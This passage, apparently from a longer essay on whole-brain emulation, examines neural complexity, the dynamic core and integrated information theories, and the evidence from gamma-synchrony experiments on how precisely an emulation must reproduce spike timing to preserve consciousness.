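A system of four units illustrates this. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair coin flips, and let the units have the states *a*, *b*, *a* XOR *b*, and *a* again. The whole system has 2 bits of entropy. Each unit has 1 bit, and the other three always determine its state, so the mutual information between a single unit and the rest averages 1 bit.

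The four units can be split into pairs in three ways. In the split between (*a*, *b*) and (*a* XOR *b*, *a*), each pair fully determines the other, so they share 2 bits. The same is true of (*a*, *a* XOR *b*) and (*b*, *a*). If the two copies of *a* are together, their pair shares only 1 bit with the other pair. The average is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.67, and the total score is about 2.67 bits.

| Four units | Average for single units | Average for pairs | Neural complexity |
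|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent coin flips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *a*, *a*, *a* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *a*, *a*, *b*, *b* | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| *a*, *b*, *a* XOR *b*, *a* | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

Four identical units are fully synchronous, yet they score lower than the mixed pattern. The gap can be far greater in larger systems, which is how the hypothesis explains the loss of consciousness in seizures, when masses of neurons fire together in a few stereotyped patterns. More synchrony in an emulation is therefore not always safer.

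The integration clause is also needed, because a high score doesn't guarantee that there is one system rather than two. In the third row, the units *a*, *a*, *b*, *b* form two unconnected pairs, yet they score higher than four identical units.

The formula also has no time variable. It depends only on how often each joint state occurs, so reordering the states, or putting an hour between them, leaves the score unchanged. Timing can affect neural complexity only through how states are defined and through the processes that produce them.

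### What counts as a state

The usual way to turn spikes into states is to divide time into bins and count the spikes in each. Suppose the bins are 100 ms long, "on" means five spikes, "off" means one, and four neurons follow the mixed pattern. A rate-coded emulation that updates its rates every 100 ms and makes them rise and fall in the same combinations still scores 2.67 bits.

An emulation that gives each neuron only its long-run average firing rate scores zero, because every neuron then fires three spikes per bin and the system has only one state. Adding independent random noise to each neuron doesn't raise the score, because the neurons still share no information.

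The same recording can show independent neurons at one bin width and a partly integrated population at another. The 100 neurons that fired in 40 Hz volleys each joined a quarter of the volleys at random. Every 100 ms bin covers four volleys, and each neuron joins them independently of the others, so the 100 ms counts of different neurons share no information. In 4 ms bins, each neuron's state has about 0.24 bits of entropy and shares about 0.11 of those bits with the other 99 neurons, because their activity indicates whether a volley is under way.

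An emulation that matched the spike count in every 100 ms bin but scattered the spikes within each bin would lose all of that shared information. A mean-field model with fast equations might keep it, because the information is only about when the volleys occur.

The 1998 hypothesis doesn't specify the width of the time bin. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) comes closest. It treats each element as a local group of neurons, such as a narrow column of cortex, and each state as a firing level lasting a few hundred milliseconds. Taken literally, that description suits rate-coded emulations well. But Tononi introduced it as a simplifying assumption for a calculation, and he had no measurements showing that the brain's states last that long.

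Some evidence suggests they are shorter. Tononi and Koch, in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (2008), describe experiments in which a magnetic pulse to an awake person's head set off a response lasting about 300 ms, made up of rapidly changing patterns that moved through several areas. Integration across the brain may well take 300 ms, then, while the brain passes through many states in that time. A single 300 ms bin would merge them into one.

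Moyal, Fekete and Shimon Edelman (a psychologist, not Gerald Edelman) instead identify the contents of consciousness with coarse-grained states defined by the system's own dynamics. The activity of a waking brain often stays in one coordinated pattern for a while and then changes abruptly, and those changes could mark the boundaries between states. This usefully removes the arbitrary bin, but it is less help to someone who has to choose a timing precision in advance, because finding the boundaries requires a recording or simulation that is already more precise than the states.

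### The 1997 jitter simulations

Edelman's group had by then tested whether fine timing matters in a reentrant circuit. The first part of *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system* (Lumer, Edelman and Tononi, 1997) describes a model of 65,000 spiking neurons. It represented parts of a primary and a secondary visual area, the matching regions of the thalamus, and the reticular nucleus, a sheet of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus. The cortical areas were layered, and two-way connections joined the layers, the areas and the thalamus.

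Given visual input, the model produced occasional episodes of synchronous oscillation at about 20 to 60 Hz, although nobody had programmed a pacemaker. By changing one property at a time, the researchers found that circuits within the cortex could sustain the rhythm alone, while loops through the thalamus amplified it. This agrees with Gray and Singer's inference that the rhythm arises in the cortex, and it makes the thalamic loops that Llinás emphasized secondary.

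The second part tested whether the synchrony had any effects. The researchers jittered the spikes, shifting their times by small random amounts. This disrupts synchrony without directly adding or removing spikes, so the rates of the jittered signals stay the same. Synchrony within about 4 ms altered both neurons' average response rates and their selectivity, meaning how much more strongly they responded to some stimuli than to others.

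This is the most useful result in the literature on the dynamic core for choosing a timing precision, because firing rates in the simulated circuit depended on spike timing. A rate-coded emulation of that circuit that dropped the timing and kept everything else would get the wrong rates.

The 4 ms figure implies a rough tolerance for timing errors. If each spike has an independent error of 2 ms, about 84% of exactly simultaneous pairs stay within 4 ms of each other. The share falls to about 65% with errors of 3 ms and about 43% with errors of 5 ms. So errors of 1 or 2 ms would probably do little harm, while errors of 5 ms would destroy most of the relevant synchrony.

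In the same simulations, reentry produced clusters of neurons that briefly stood out sharply from their neighbours. The clusters appeared abruptly, through a phase transition, and collapsed below a certain threshold. Tononi and colleagues suggest that slower conduction along nerve fibres, or weaker voltage-dependent connections (which transmit well only when the receiving neuron is already active), might cause such a collapse in a real brain.

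If that is right, a team could increase an emulation's errors or delays step by step, see almost no change, and then lose the whole cluster at the next step. A test at a single setting wouldn't show how close the emulation was to that point. A wiring map like that of the fly also lacks conduction delays.

The simulations have limits. The 4 ms window depends on how long inputs continue to affect the receiving neurons, which is a value the researchers set. The model covered only two visual areas, a tiny part of any possible dynamic core. Response rates and selectivity are also properties of visual processing, which can occur without consciousness. The same experiment in a living brain would be more convincing. In *Informational lesions*, Han, Qian and colleagues presented a tool for this that uses light to disturb spike timing and synchrony in genetically modified neurons. They noted that the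 role of synchrony had been hard to test experimentally.

### A slow window on a fast mechanism

A process lasting hundreds of milliseconds can depend on differences of 4 ms. The neuron with 100 inputs described earlier fires on nearly every 40 Hz volley but hardly ever when its inputs are independent. Suppose that every 100 ms a coin flip, *b*, decides whether the inputs arrive in volleys or independently, with their rates unchanged. The neuron then usually fires either four times in the 100 ms or not at all, so its spike count over that period carries the full bit *b*, although the average rates of its inputs carry none of it.

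If that neuron is the unit that shows *b* in the mixed pattern, a plain rate model gives it the same output every time, perhaps two spikes per 100 ms. The unit that computes *a* XOR *b* then copies *a*, or its opposite. Neural complexity falls from 2.67 bits to 1.75, even though every state in the calculation is a 100 ms spike count. Jitter does damage through its effect on the next neuron. It hardly changes the spike counts directly, because errors of 3 ms push only about one spike in 40 across the edge of a 100 ms bin.

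Reentry can compound the effect of timing errors. If a signal takes 10 ms to travel between two areas, a round trip takes 20 ms, and ten round trips fit into 200 ms. A timing error that weakens the signal by 5% on each round trip leaves 60% of it after ten, while one that weakens it by 20% leaves 11%.

A model could keep the slow integration without the fast mechanism if the resulting loss were constant. Making the connections 25% stronger would exactly cancel a 20% loss, and modellers who fit their parameters to data routinely make corrections of this kind, often without knowing it. The correction fails in the coin-flip example because the synchrony changes from one moment to the next, and no fixed connection strength gives four spikes in one case and none in the other.

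A better model would give each group of neurons two variables, its firing rate and how tightly its spikes cluster in time, and let both determine the group's effect on others. This model would have no individual spikes, but it could still reproduce the four spikes and the silence, along with the slow states built on them. The dynamic core hypothesis doesn't rule it out. In his summary in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi attributes consciousness to interactions among groups of neurons, not to a property of brain cells as such. The model is difficult in practice because the modeller needs correct equations for how synchrony arises and what it does in every situation the emulation will meet. In a spiking emulation, both follow from the behaviour of the neurons.

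The requirement is harder for event-abstracted emulations to meet. They can take on any number of joint states, so they could have high neural complexity. But the programmer would have to use some other rule to produce the effect of each volley. It is also unclear what integration "within hundreds of milliseconds" would mean for a system that has discarded the intervals between its events.

### The time grain in integrated information theory

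Tononi later developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ measures roughly how much the whole system's causal powers exceed those of its parts. Because the theory grew out of the core hypothesis, its treatment of time is some guide to what the core requires.

In the 2004 version, Tononi based the timescale on experience. A sensory experience develops gradually, taking up to 100 to 200 ms to form fully, and a single conscious moment lasts no longer than 2 to 3 seconds. In his 2008 statement of the theory, he put the relevant timescale at tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

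The psychological evidence supports this range only indirectly. A percept that takes 150 ms to form could arise from a series of shorter neural states, so its formation time doesn't show how long each state lasts.

Later versions of the theory define the timescale differently. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) replaced the earlier measure of a system's average behaviour with one that depends on its state at a given moment. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) then made it an axiom that every experience has a particular grain in space and time. The theory identifies this as the grain at which integrated information is greatest. The fourth version, published in 2023, keeps this rule.

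The rule makes an intermediate timescale plausible for a brain. Within a tenth of a millisecond, most neurons have no chance to affect one another, so there is little to integrate. After ten seconds, the effects of any particular state have mostly faded. But the calculation is far too large to carry out on a brain, so "tens to hundreds of milliseconds" remains an estimate. The theory's record on timing is also mixed, since a prediction about sustained synchrony failed in a large test.

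Even if the grain were known precisely, it would not determine how much timing error an emulation can tolerate. If the grain were 100 ms, the states that matter would each last 100 ms, but timing errors of 5 ms could still produce the wrong states, as in the coin-flip example. Choosing a suitable time step would not be enough to meet the theory's requirement either. Supporters of the theory apply it to the physical computer rather than the simulated brain, so the relevant grain would be that of the computer's circuits.

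### Objections to the core hypothesis

Neural complexity measures statistical dependence, which doesn't require interaction. The four units in the mixed pattern could be four lamps wired to a machine that flips two coins. The lamps don't affect one another, but they still score 2.67 bits. A recording of a brain's activity, played back on a million lamps, would have the same neural complexity as the brain, so this measure alone couldn't distinguish an emulation from a replay.

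Tononi and colleagues knew this. They noted that integration reflects interaction only if the system is isolated or receives a constant amount of correlated input, and that separating dependence from causation takes further assumptions or an experiment. Tononi's reply was Φ, which is calculated by perturbing part of the system and observing the effect on the rest. Perturbing one lamp has no effect on the others. Φ is a good reply, and emulation builders have an advantage over neuroscientists in using it, because in an emulation they can perturb any unit, restore the saved state and try again. But the need for perturbation also means that the 1998 measure is not adequate by itself.

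The measures are also impractical to calculate exactly, because a system of *N* units can be split in two in 2^(N−1) − 1 ways. That is 524,287 ways for 20 units and a 91-digit number for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Tononi and colleagues put the limit for an exhaustive search at one or two dozen units and suggested random sampling for anything larger. So nobody can certify by exact calculation that an emulation has a core. A builder has to rely on an approximation, and must again decide which bins to use when choosing one.

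When Tononi and Sporns altered random networks step by step to maximize neural complexity, they got modular networks, like the real cortex. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) objects that such networks can integrate information only by synchronizing globally, which is inefficient. Defenders of the core can agree that global synchrony is a poor mechanism. Sarasso and colleagues themselves stress that the extent of large-scale synchrony is not a sufficient measure, because synchronous activity can be stereotyped, as in seizures. The criticism still counts against the idea that maximizing neural complexity explains how the brain is wired.

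Sarasso and colleagues found 182 studies that applied some measure related to complexity to human consciousness, in sleep, anaesthesia, brain injury and other conditions. Every study that compared the presence of consciousness with its absence found more complexity when people were conscious. This unanimity is impressive, but it is probably due in part to failed measures going unpublished. Most of the studies did not calculate neural complexity itself, and only 23 perturbed the brain directly. The results support complexity as a marker of consciousness but are much weaker evidence that consciousness consists in it. An earlier review, *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, found no consensus on which brain processes reliably indicate consciousness. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* (2026) still lists Edelman's theory among the candidates.

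Sarasso and colleagues list finding the right grain in space and time as a problem for future experiments. Some evidence comes from the dozens of studies in their collection that used functional MRI, which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen and typically takes a second or two to scan the brain once. The differences between conscious and unconscious people in those scans survive averaging over 40 or more gamma cycles, so a good rate-coded emulation could probably reproduce them. But spike timing in the scanned brains was intact, so the scans cannot show whether the slow patterns would have existed without it.

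## Checking whether gamma synchrony tracks what people see

If synchrony helps make people conscious of what they see, it should be stronger when a person notices something than when the same thing reaches the eye unnoticed. The 40 Hz proposals imply this directly, and the dynamic core hypothesis implies it more loosely, because reentry should produce synchrony. Researchers have tested the idea since the 1990s, and their results conflict partly because they have used "gamma" for several different measurements.

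### The contrast method

Most of the tests compare trials when a person sees a stimulus with trials when the same person misses it, keeping the stimulus as constant as possible. The experimenter may show a picture so faint that people notice it only about half the time. In masking, a word flashed for 30 ms is easy to read alone but becomes invisible if a pattern follows it immediately. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and people see one and then the other although neither picture changes.

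Any difference in brain activity between the two kinds of trial is a candidate correlate of consciousness, but it may instead come from a confound. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of 37 studies that used electrodes inside the human skull, divides the confounds into causes and consequences of seeing. A person who happens to be alert or attending to the right spot is more likely to notice a faint picture, so the difference may reflect attention. Someone who has noticed the picture then remembers it, makes a decision and prepares to press a button, so the difference may reflect the report. Masking often adds a third confound, because a stronger mask is a different stimulus.

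Some experimenters ask for no report and instead infer what people see from involuntary eye movements or from how strong the stimulus is. This removes the button press, but people may still think about what they saw, and with nothing to do they may pay less attention. Reports can also mislead, since a cautious person may answer "no" after a faint glimpse.

Positive contrasts, however many or however perfect, can show only that synchrony accompanies seeing, not that seeing requires it. One clear case of seeing without synchrony would show that synchrony isn't necessary, so negative results matter more than positive ones for judging emulations.

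### What the electrodes measure

An electrode on the scalp or in the brain usually picks up a field, the summed voltage of many thousands of neurons. Gamma power is the strength of that field's fluctuations at gamma frequencies. Field coherence is a stable phase relation between the fields at two places. Spike synchrony means that particular pairs of neurons fire together, which neither gamma power nor field coherence requires.

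Power from about 70 to 150 Hz, or "high gamma", mostly follows how much nearby neurons are firing, whether or not they fire rhythmically. More high gamma for seen pictures than for unseen ones may therefore reflect higher firing rates rather than greater synchrony.

| Measurement | What it mostly reflects | What an emulation needs in order to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| High-gamma power | How much nearby neurons fire | Firing rates over short windows |
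| Narrowband gamma power | A local group rhythm | Spikes, or mean-field equations fast enough to oscillate |
| Field coherence | Rhythms in two places with a stable lag | Group rhythms and steady delays between areas |
| Spike synchrony | Coinciding spikes of individual neurons | Spike times |

Timing errors in individual spikes have little effect on field coherence. Independent errors of 3 ms separate most pairs of coincident spikes but leave a 40 Hz rhythm at 75% of its strength, as calculated earlier. The rhythm's phase hardly changes because the errors average out over thousands of neurons. Electrodes in two areas would therefore measure nearly the same coherence as before, unless background noise was strong relative to the weakened rhythm.

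Timing errors shared by a whole area, however, weaken phase locking between areas. If the delay between two areas varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2 ms, phase locking at 53 Hz falls to about 80% of its original value. With a standard deviation of 5 ms, it falls to about 25%. An emulation that had to reproduce only field coherence could therefore tolerate timing errors in single spikes but would have to keep its long-distance delays steady.

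### Rivalry in squinting cats

The best evidence that spike timing follows perception comes from cats. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake cats whose eyes had been misaligned from an early age. Such cats perceive the views from their two eyes in alternation instead of fusing them. If each eye is shown a pattern moving in a different direction, the cat's eyes drift along with the pattern it perceives, so an experimenter can tell which eye's view that is.

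When the researchers showed a pattern to only one of the cat's eyes, the neurons responding to it fired in a synchronized gamma rhythm. The researchers then showed the other eye a competing pattern. Neurons responding to the pattern the cat still perceived became more synchronous and their rhythm became more regular, while neurons responding to the pattern it no longer perceived became less synchronous and less regular. Firing rates did not change in either group.

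A rate-coded emulation of that patch of cortex would not show which pattern the cat saw, because the two groups of neurons would be equally active. A difference in timing at one stage could become a difference in rate at the next, as with the neuron with 100 inputs described earlier. An emulation without the timing would need another way to select between the patterns, or it might see the wrong one.

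The experiment gives a good reason to keep spike timing in a faithful copy of a visual system, but it does not show that synchrony is a condition of being conscious, because a cat that sees the wrong pattern is still conscious. The cats also had abnormal visual wiring. A cat presumably attends to whatever it perceives, so the synchrony may have followed attention. The primary visual cortex may also be the wrong place to look. In monkeys with normal vision, most neurons there follow the physical stimulus during rivalry, whereas neurons in higher visual areas change their firing rates when the percept changes.

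### Faces and words at the scalp

In 1999 Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a similar effect in people. They used "Mooney faces", pictures in pure black and white that most people recognize as faces when upright but see as meaningless blotches when upside down. Participants pressed a button to say whether they saw a face. When they saw one, gamma rhythms at electrodes far apart on the scalp locked together around the time of recognition. Synchrony then became unusually weak for a period, and the locking returned around the time of the button press.

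The brief locking fit the idea that the brain assembles a percept and then dissolves the assembly before doing something else. But the upright and inverted pictures were different stimuli. The second episode of locking coincided with a movement, which shows that long-distance gamma synchrony is not specific to seeing.

Rodriguez also worked on a better-controlled experiment, published in 2007 as *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*. Melloni, Molina and colleagues showed 15 people a word for 33 ms, with a geometric mask before and after it. About half a second later, a second word appeared, and the participants judged whether it was the same. Changing the brightness of the masks made the first word either visible or invisible. Participants judged 94.5% of trials correctly when it was visible and 52.2%, about chance, when it was not.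 The researchers also recorded responses to the masks without a word and subtracted them to remove the effect of brightness.

People still processed the invisible words. In a separate experiment with 20 people, participants responded to a word 15 ms faster when it followed an invisible word related in meaning. So the comparison of visible and invisible words was between two kinds of processing.

The earliest difference between visible and invisible words came 80 to 130 ms after the word appeared, when phase locking at 50 to 57 Hz across all pairs of the 64 electrodes was higher for visible words. Gamma power and average voltage did not differ at that time. Other differences emerged later, including a slower wave of voltage and a rhythm at 5 to 6 Hz over the front of the head, which the team linked to memory. They proposed that the brief long-distance synchrony enables consciousness and triggers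 the later events.

To measure phase locking, the team took the phase difference between two electrodes on each trial, represented it as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the corresponding direction, and averaged the arrows:

PLV = |(1/*N*) Σ exp(*i*(φ₁ − φ₂))|.

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases at the two electrodes and *N* is the number of trials. If the second electrode always lags by a quarter of a cycle, all the arrows point the same way and the value is 1, so a value of 1 does not mean that two areas are active at the same instant. If the lag is random, the arrows largely cancel, and with 80 trials the value is about 0.1 by chance. The lags in this experiment did not cluster around zero, which the researchers took as evidence that the two electrodes were not just recording the same source.

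The early timing, 80 to 130 ms, is a strength because a decision or a button press is less likely to explain the difference. The statistics are less impressive, because the *p* value was 0.044 and the team had searched the map of times and frequencies for promising windows, then tested them on the same data. The measurement also used sliding windows of 128 ms, which cover almost seven cycles at 53 Hz, so it could not show whether synchrony formed within one or two cycles, as Crick and Koch's account of attention would require.

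### Eyes and muscles

A more basic problem with scalp recordings is that muscles also produce signals at gamma frequencies. In 2007 Emma Whitham and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that temporarily paralysed their muscles but left them awake. Most of the scalp signal above 20 Hz disappeared, because it had come from muscles in the head and neck.

The next year Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues traced a well-known burst of gamma to the eyes. Even when people try to hold their gaze steady, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades, and the eye muscles give off a sharp electrical pulse at each jump. The jumps become rare just after a new picture appears, then frequent again around 200 to 300 ms after its appearance. Averaged over many trials, the pulses look like a burst of gamma in response to the picture. Each pulse reaches many electrodes, so it can also look like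 synchrony between distant parts of the brain.

Any scalp study that found its gamma effect at around 250 ms is now suspect unless the experimenters removed the pulses from microsaccades. The recognition effect of 1999 falls close to that time. The main effect that Melloni and colleagues found is less suspect because it came earlier and without a change in power. They discarded trials with large eye movements, but microsaccade pulses are too small for that filter to catch reliably. Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of this contamination.

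### The same words, recorded inside the skull

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some of these patients volunteer for experiments. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, showed ten such patients words for 29 ms and made some of the words visible by leaving out the second mask, which otherwise followed the word. They kept the signals local by comparing nearby contacts on the same electrode, which gave them 176 recording sites.

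Between 100 and 200 ms after they appeared, invisible words raised high-gamma power about as much as visible words did. After 200 ms, visible words produced a much larger and longer increase. So gamma power can rise without awareness, but a strong, lasting increase accompanied awareness.

Phase synchrony and power changed differently, which is a good reason not to treat them as interchangeable. Across 1,283 pairs of sites, visible words increased synchrony between 300 and 500 ms in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz), where power was falling at the time. The researchers detected no increase in synchrony in the high-gamma band, where power was rising sharply.

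It also conflicts with the scalp result, in which the synchrony appeared at 50 to 57 Hz and about 200 ms earlier. The intracranial signals are cleaner, but the electrodes sat where each patient's surgeons needed them. Most electrode pairs lay within a single region, and Gaillard and colleagues could rarely compare the front of the brain with the back. They could have missed a brief gamma link between those areas. They could compare the two hemispheres, and there too the synchrony that increased with visible words was in the beta band.

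A slower rhythm is physically plausible over long distances because signals take several milliseconds or more to cross the brain, which is a large part of a gamma cycle but a small part of a 50 ms beta cycle. With a slower rhythm, an emulation could also time spikes less precisely. For a given loss of strength, the tolerable timing error is inversely proportional to the frequency, so a 20 Hz rhythm allows errors twice as large as a 40 Hz rhythm. Timing errors of 5 ms leave 82% of the strength of a 20 Hz rhythm, compared with 45% at 40 Hz. A plain rate model that averages over 100 ms would still lose the rhythm.

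The visible words in this experiment lacked the second mask, so they were easier to process from the start, and the patients could do their task properly only when the words were visible. The late beta synchrony may therefore reflect either seeing the word or deciding what to say about it.

### Seeing without gamma

In 2012, Jaan Aru and colleagues tested whether gamma power tracks visibility by showing six patients pictures near the threshold of visibility. The researchers made a picture easier to see either by degrading it less or by showing the patient a clear version beforehand. Both methods increased how often patients reported seeing the picture by about the same amount. If high gamma in the higher visual cortex reflects conscious perception, both should increase it. Of seven recording sites that responded more strongly to one category of picture, six responded more when the picture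 was less degraded, and none responded more after the preview.

*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* also replies that a preview may change what people are willing to report rather than what they experience. Later work on faces partly supports this reply. In a 2017 experiment with five patients, high gamma power in the fusiform gyrus, an area that responds strongly to faces, tracked how visible a face seemed more closely than it tracked the strength of the image. But high gamma power evidently depends on much besides awareness, since in a 2014 experiment that did not require participants to report whether they saw a faint ring, it increased when the ring was invisible and decreased when it was visible.

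Those three results concern how active an area is, not synchrony, and a rate-coded emulation could in principle reproduce all of them.

A 2015 study by Dora Hermes and colleagues is more relevant because they looked for the narrowband rhythm that the 40 Hz proposals were originally about. They recorded from the surface of patients' visual cortex while they looked at many kinds of image. Gratings of black and white stripes reliably produced narrowband gamma, but noise patterns and many natural images did not, even though the patients could see them well. The researchers concluded that gamma oscillations are not necessary for seeing.

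If that is right, the strict requirement fails, because most of what people look at is not striped. But supporters of gamma could cite Nicolas Brunet, Pascal Fries and colleagues, who recorded clear gamma in the visual cortex of monkeys freely inspecting natural images. The two studies differed in species, electrodes and eye movements. The human result makes it implausible that seeing requires a strong, widespread gamma rhythm, but it doesn't exclude synchrony among a few cells, which could fire together without changing the field much.

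Christof Koch, who with Crick had started much of this work, reviewed the evidence in 2016 with Marcello Massimini, Melanie Boly and Giulio Tononi. They listed gamma activity among the markers of consciousness that had turned out to be illusory. They argued that many supporting experiments had failed to separate seeing a stimulus from attending to it. When experimenters did separate the two, the upper part of the gamma band followed attention whether or not people saw the stimulus, and only a middle part followed visibility. They also cited the evidence from natural images, and added that gamma synchrony can persist under anaesthesia and can accompany emotional responses to stimuli that people don't consciously see.

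Most of those arguments show that gamma synchrony is not *sufficient* for consciousness. In the review, only the evidence from natural images counts directly against its being necessary. The middle part of the gamma band still followed visibility, so "illusory" is a little strong, but the verdict is fair when applied to gamma as a general test for consciousness. An assessor who found a 40 Hz rhythm in an emulation would learn very little about whether it was conscious.

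### The Cogitate experiment

Tononi's own theory nevertheless led to a prediction about gamma synchrony, which a large experiment tested. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of the two rival theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and registered both publicly. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

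Supporters of the first theory, integrated information theory, expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. According to the second, global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it across the brain.

The experiment had 256 participants. Functional MRI scanners recorded from 120 of them, magnetic sensors around the head (MEG) from 102, and electrodes inside the skull from 34. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and pressed a button only for a few chosen targets. All the pictures were easy to see, and the main analyses used those that had nothing to do with the current task.

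Unlike the contrast method, this design had no unseen trials, so it can't isolate activity that occurs only with consciousness. But it is well suited to testing whether something is necessary. If a person plainly sees a face for 1.5 seconds, anything necessary for seeing it should be present throughout.

Supporters of integrated information theory predicted sustained gamma synchrony between areas that respond most strongly to faces or objects and the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. They reasoned that the higher areas supply the general category, such as "face", while V1 and V2 supply the contours and their positions. Seeing a particular face in a particular place requires both, and synchrony should show that the two sets of areas are interacting. Supporters of the workspace theory instead predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

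The researchers tested whether the phase difference between two areas was more consistent from trial to trial for the preferred kind of picture. In the intracranial recordings, they found more synchrony between category-preferring sites and V1 or V2, but it ended within 0.75 seconds and occurred at 2 to 25 Hz, not in the gamma band. MEG gave a similar pattern, and neither theory passed its test on this measure.

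The stimulus-evoked response accounted for most of even that brief synchrony. When a picture appears, each visual area responds with a fairly stereotyped wave of voltage. If two areas produce their waves at regular times after the picture, the phase difference between them will stay steady across trials even if neither area affects the other.

Supporters of integrated information theory blamed the result on sparse electrode coverage of early visual cortex. Only 12 of the intracranial electrodes lay in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the final analysis included sites that had responded only briefly, although the registered plan called for sites with sustained responses. They pointed out that people make more microsaccades after the first half-second, and that each one moves the image onto different neurons in V1, which could break up a sustained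 link between any two fixed sites. The relevant synchrony may also be at lower frequencies.

The point about 12 electrodes is a good one. For the intracranial measurements, the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured the absence of the predicted synchrony by between 1.15 and 4.9 to one. The lower figure is almost no evidence either way. The complaint about site selection is weaker, because the results were similar when the researchers analysed only activated electrodes. MEG, which covers the whole head, also favoured the absence of gamma synchrony, by more than three to one, but it blurs neighbouring areas and detects weak gamma poorly. The theory's supporters suggested lower frequencies only after the gamma prediction had failed, and the low-frequency synchrony did not last as long as the pictures did.

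An exploratory analysis instead measured whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together, regardless of phase. With the evoked response removed, it did find gamma-band links between object-preferring sites and V1 or V2, but these were also brief. It also found links with the prefrontal cortex at about the time the workspace theory predicts. A model without spikes could reproduce such links if its equations were fast enough, because the links depend on the rise and fall of activity in groups of neurons.

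Cogitate Consortium and colleagues did find that high-gamma power stayed elevated for as long as the picture was on the screen at 25 of 657 sites in the back of the brain, and 13 of those sites responded most strongly to a particular category. High gamma mostly reflects firing, so a rate-coded emulation could preserve this signal. The signal may track the stimulus instead of the experience, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

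This failure doesn't count against the older synchrony proposals. The consortium notes that synchrony theory, as Melloni and Singer have defended it, does not make the same prediction. On that view, a short burst of synchrony may be enough to bring something into consciousness. Melloni and colleagues found such a burst in 2007, lasting around 100 ms, and remarked that it was hard to reconcile with theories that expect a sustained response. An emulation builder can reasonably assume that gamma phase between these areas need not hold steady for as long as an experience lasts, but the emulation may still need to reproduce a short burst of synchrony at the start of each percept.

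### The thalamus and single neurons

Llinás's version of the 40 Hz hypothesis gave a special role to thalamic nuclei that project widely across the cortex, and recent recordings suggest that those nuclei are important. In 2022 Sharif Kronemer and colleagues recorded from the thalamus of seven patients who were watching for faint faces. About 250 ms after a face appeared, a voltage wave occurred there only if the patient saw the face. In 2025 Fang and colleagues recorded from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of five patients who were watching for faint gratings. The patients could not prepare a response until 650 ms after a grating appeared, but activity began to differ between seen and unseen gratings at about 200 ms. The difference was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, which connect widely, than in the ventral nuclei. The intralaminar and medial nuclei also seemed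 to influence the prefrontal cortex more than it influenced them.

This supports Llinás's view of the anatomy but not of the frequency. The thalamic rhythm that appeared to organize the exchange was theta, which has only a few cycles per second. One theta cycle lasts well over 100 ms, so timing errors of 5 ms would barely disturb it. The patients still had to report what they saw, and *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* leaves open whether the thalamic signals are part of consciousness or come before or after it.

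Field recordings from any brain area cannot show how individual spikes are timed relative to one another. That requires electrodes fine enough to record single neurons, which few patients have. Vanhoyland and colleagues (2025) used such electrodes in four people, in an object-responsive visual area on the side of the brain. Neurons fired more strongly to pictures that the person reported seeing. During rivalry, firing rates predicted which picture the person would see next up to 1.5 seconds before the person reported the change. Earlier recordings from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, also showed neurons whose firing tracked what people saw.

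In the human brain areas where researchers have recorded single cells, firing rates carry a good deal of information about the percept, unlike in the squinting cats. The two findings are compatible because the human recordings came from higher areas, whose rates may depend on synchrony in lower areas. An emulation must therefore generate these rates from its own inputs, not just match those recorded in an intact brain, and it may need to reproduce the spike timing to do so.

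One of the medial temporal studies did suggest that timing matters, though on a coarser scale. In 2017 Thomas Reber and colleagues showed 21 patients a rapid stream of pictures, in which people often miss the second of two targets. Neurons still responded to many of the missed pictures, but more weakly and later. The team argued that awareness depends on the precise pattern of firing, not just on whether the right neurons are active. But an emulation could reproduce these delays without making any two neurons fire within a few milliseconds of each other.

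The review lists seven single-neuron studies in people that compare seen with unseen stimuli. They mainly report how strongly neurons fire, when they start firing, and what can be read from their activity. None tests whether neurons lock their spikes to one another or to a phase of the gamma cycle when a person becomes conscious of a stimulus. The Cogitate experiment did not record single neurons, but a related project has been repeating its design in monkeys with electrodes that can.

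## Checking synchrony against seizures, deep sleep and anaesthesia

The experiments on faces, words and rivalry compared different moments in people who were awake throughout. Deep sleep, anaesthesia and some seizures allow a simpler test because people lose consciousness altogether. If synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, it should decline when consciousness does, but it often increases.

### What cortical neurons do in each state

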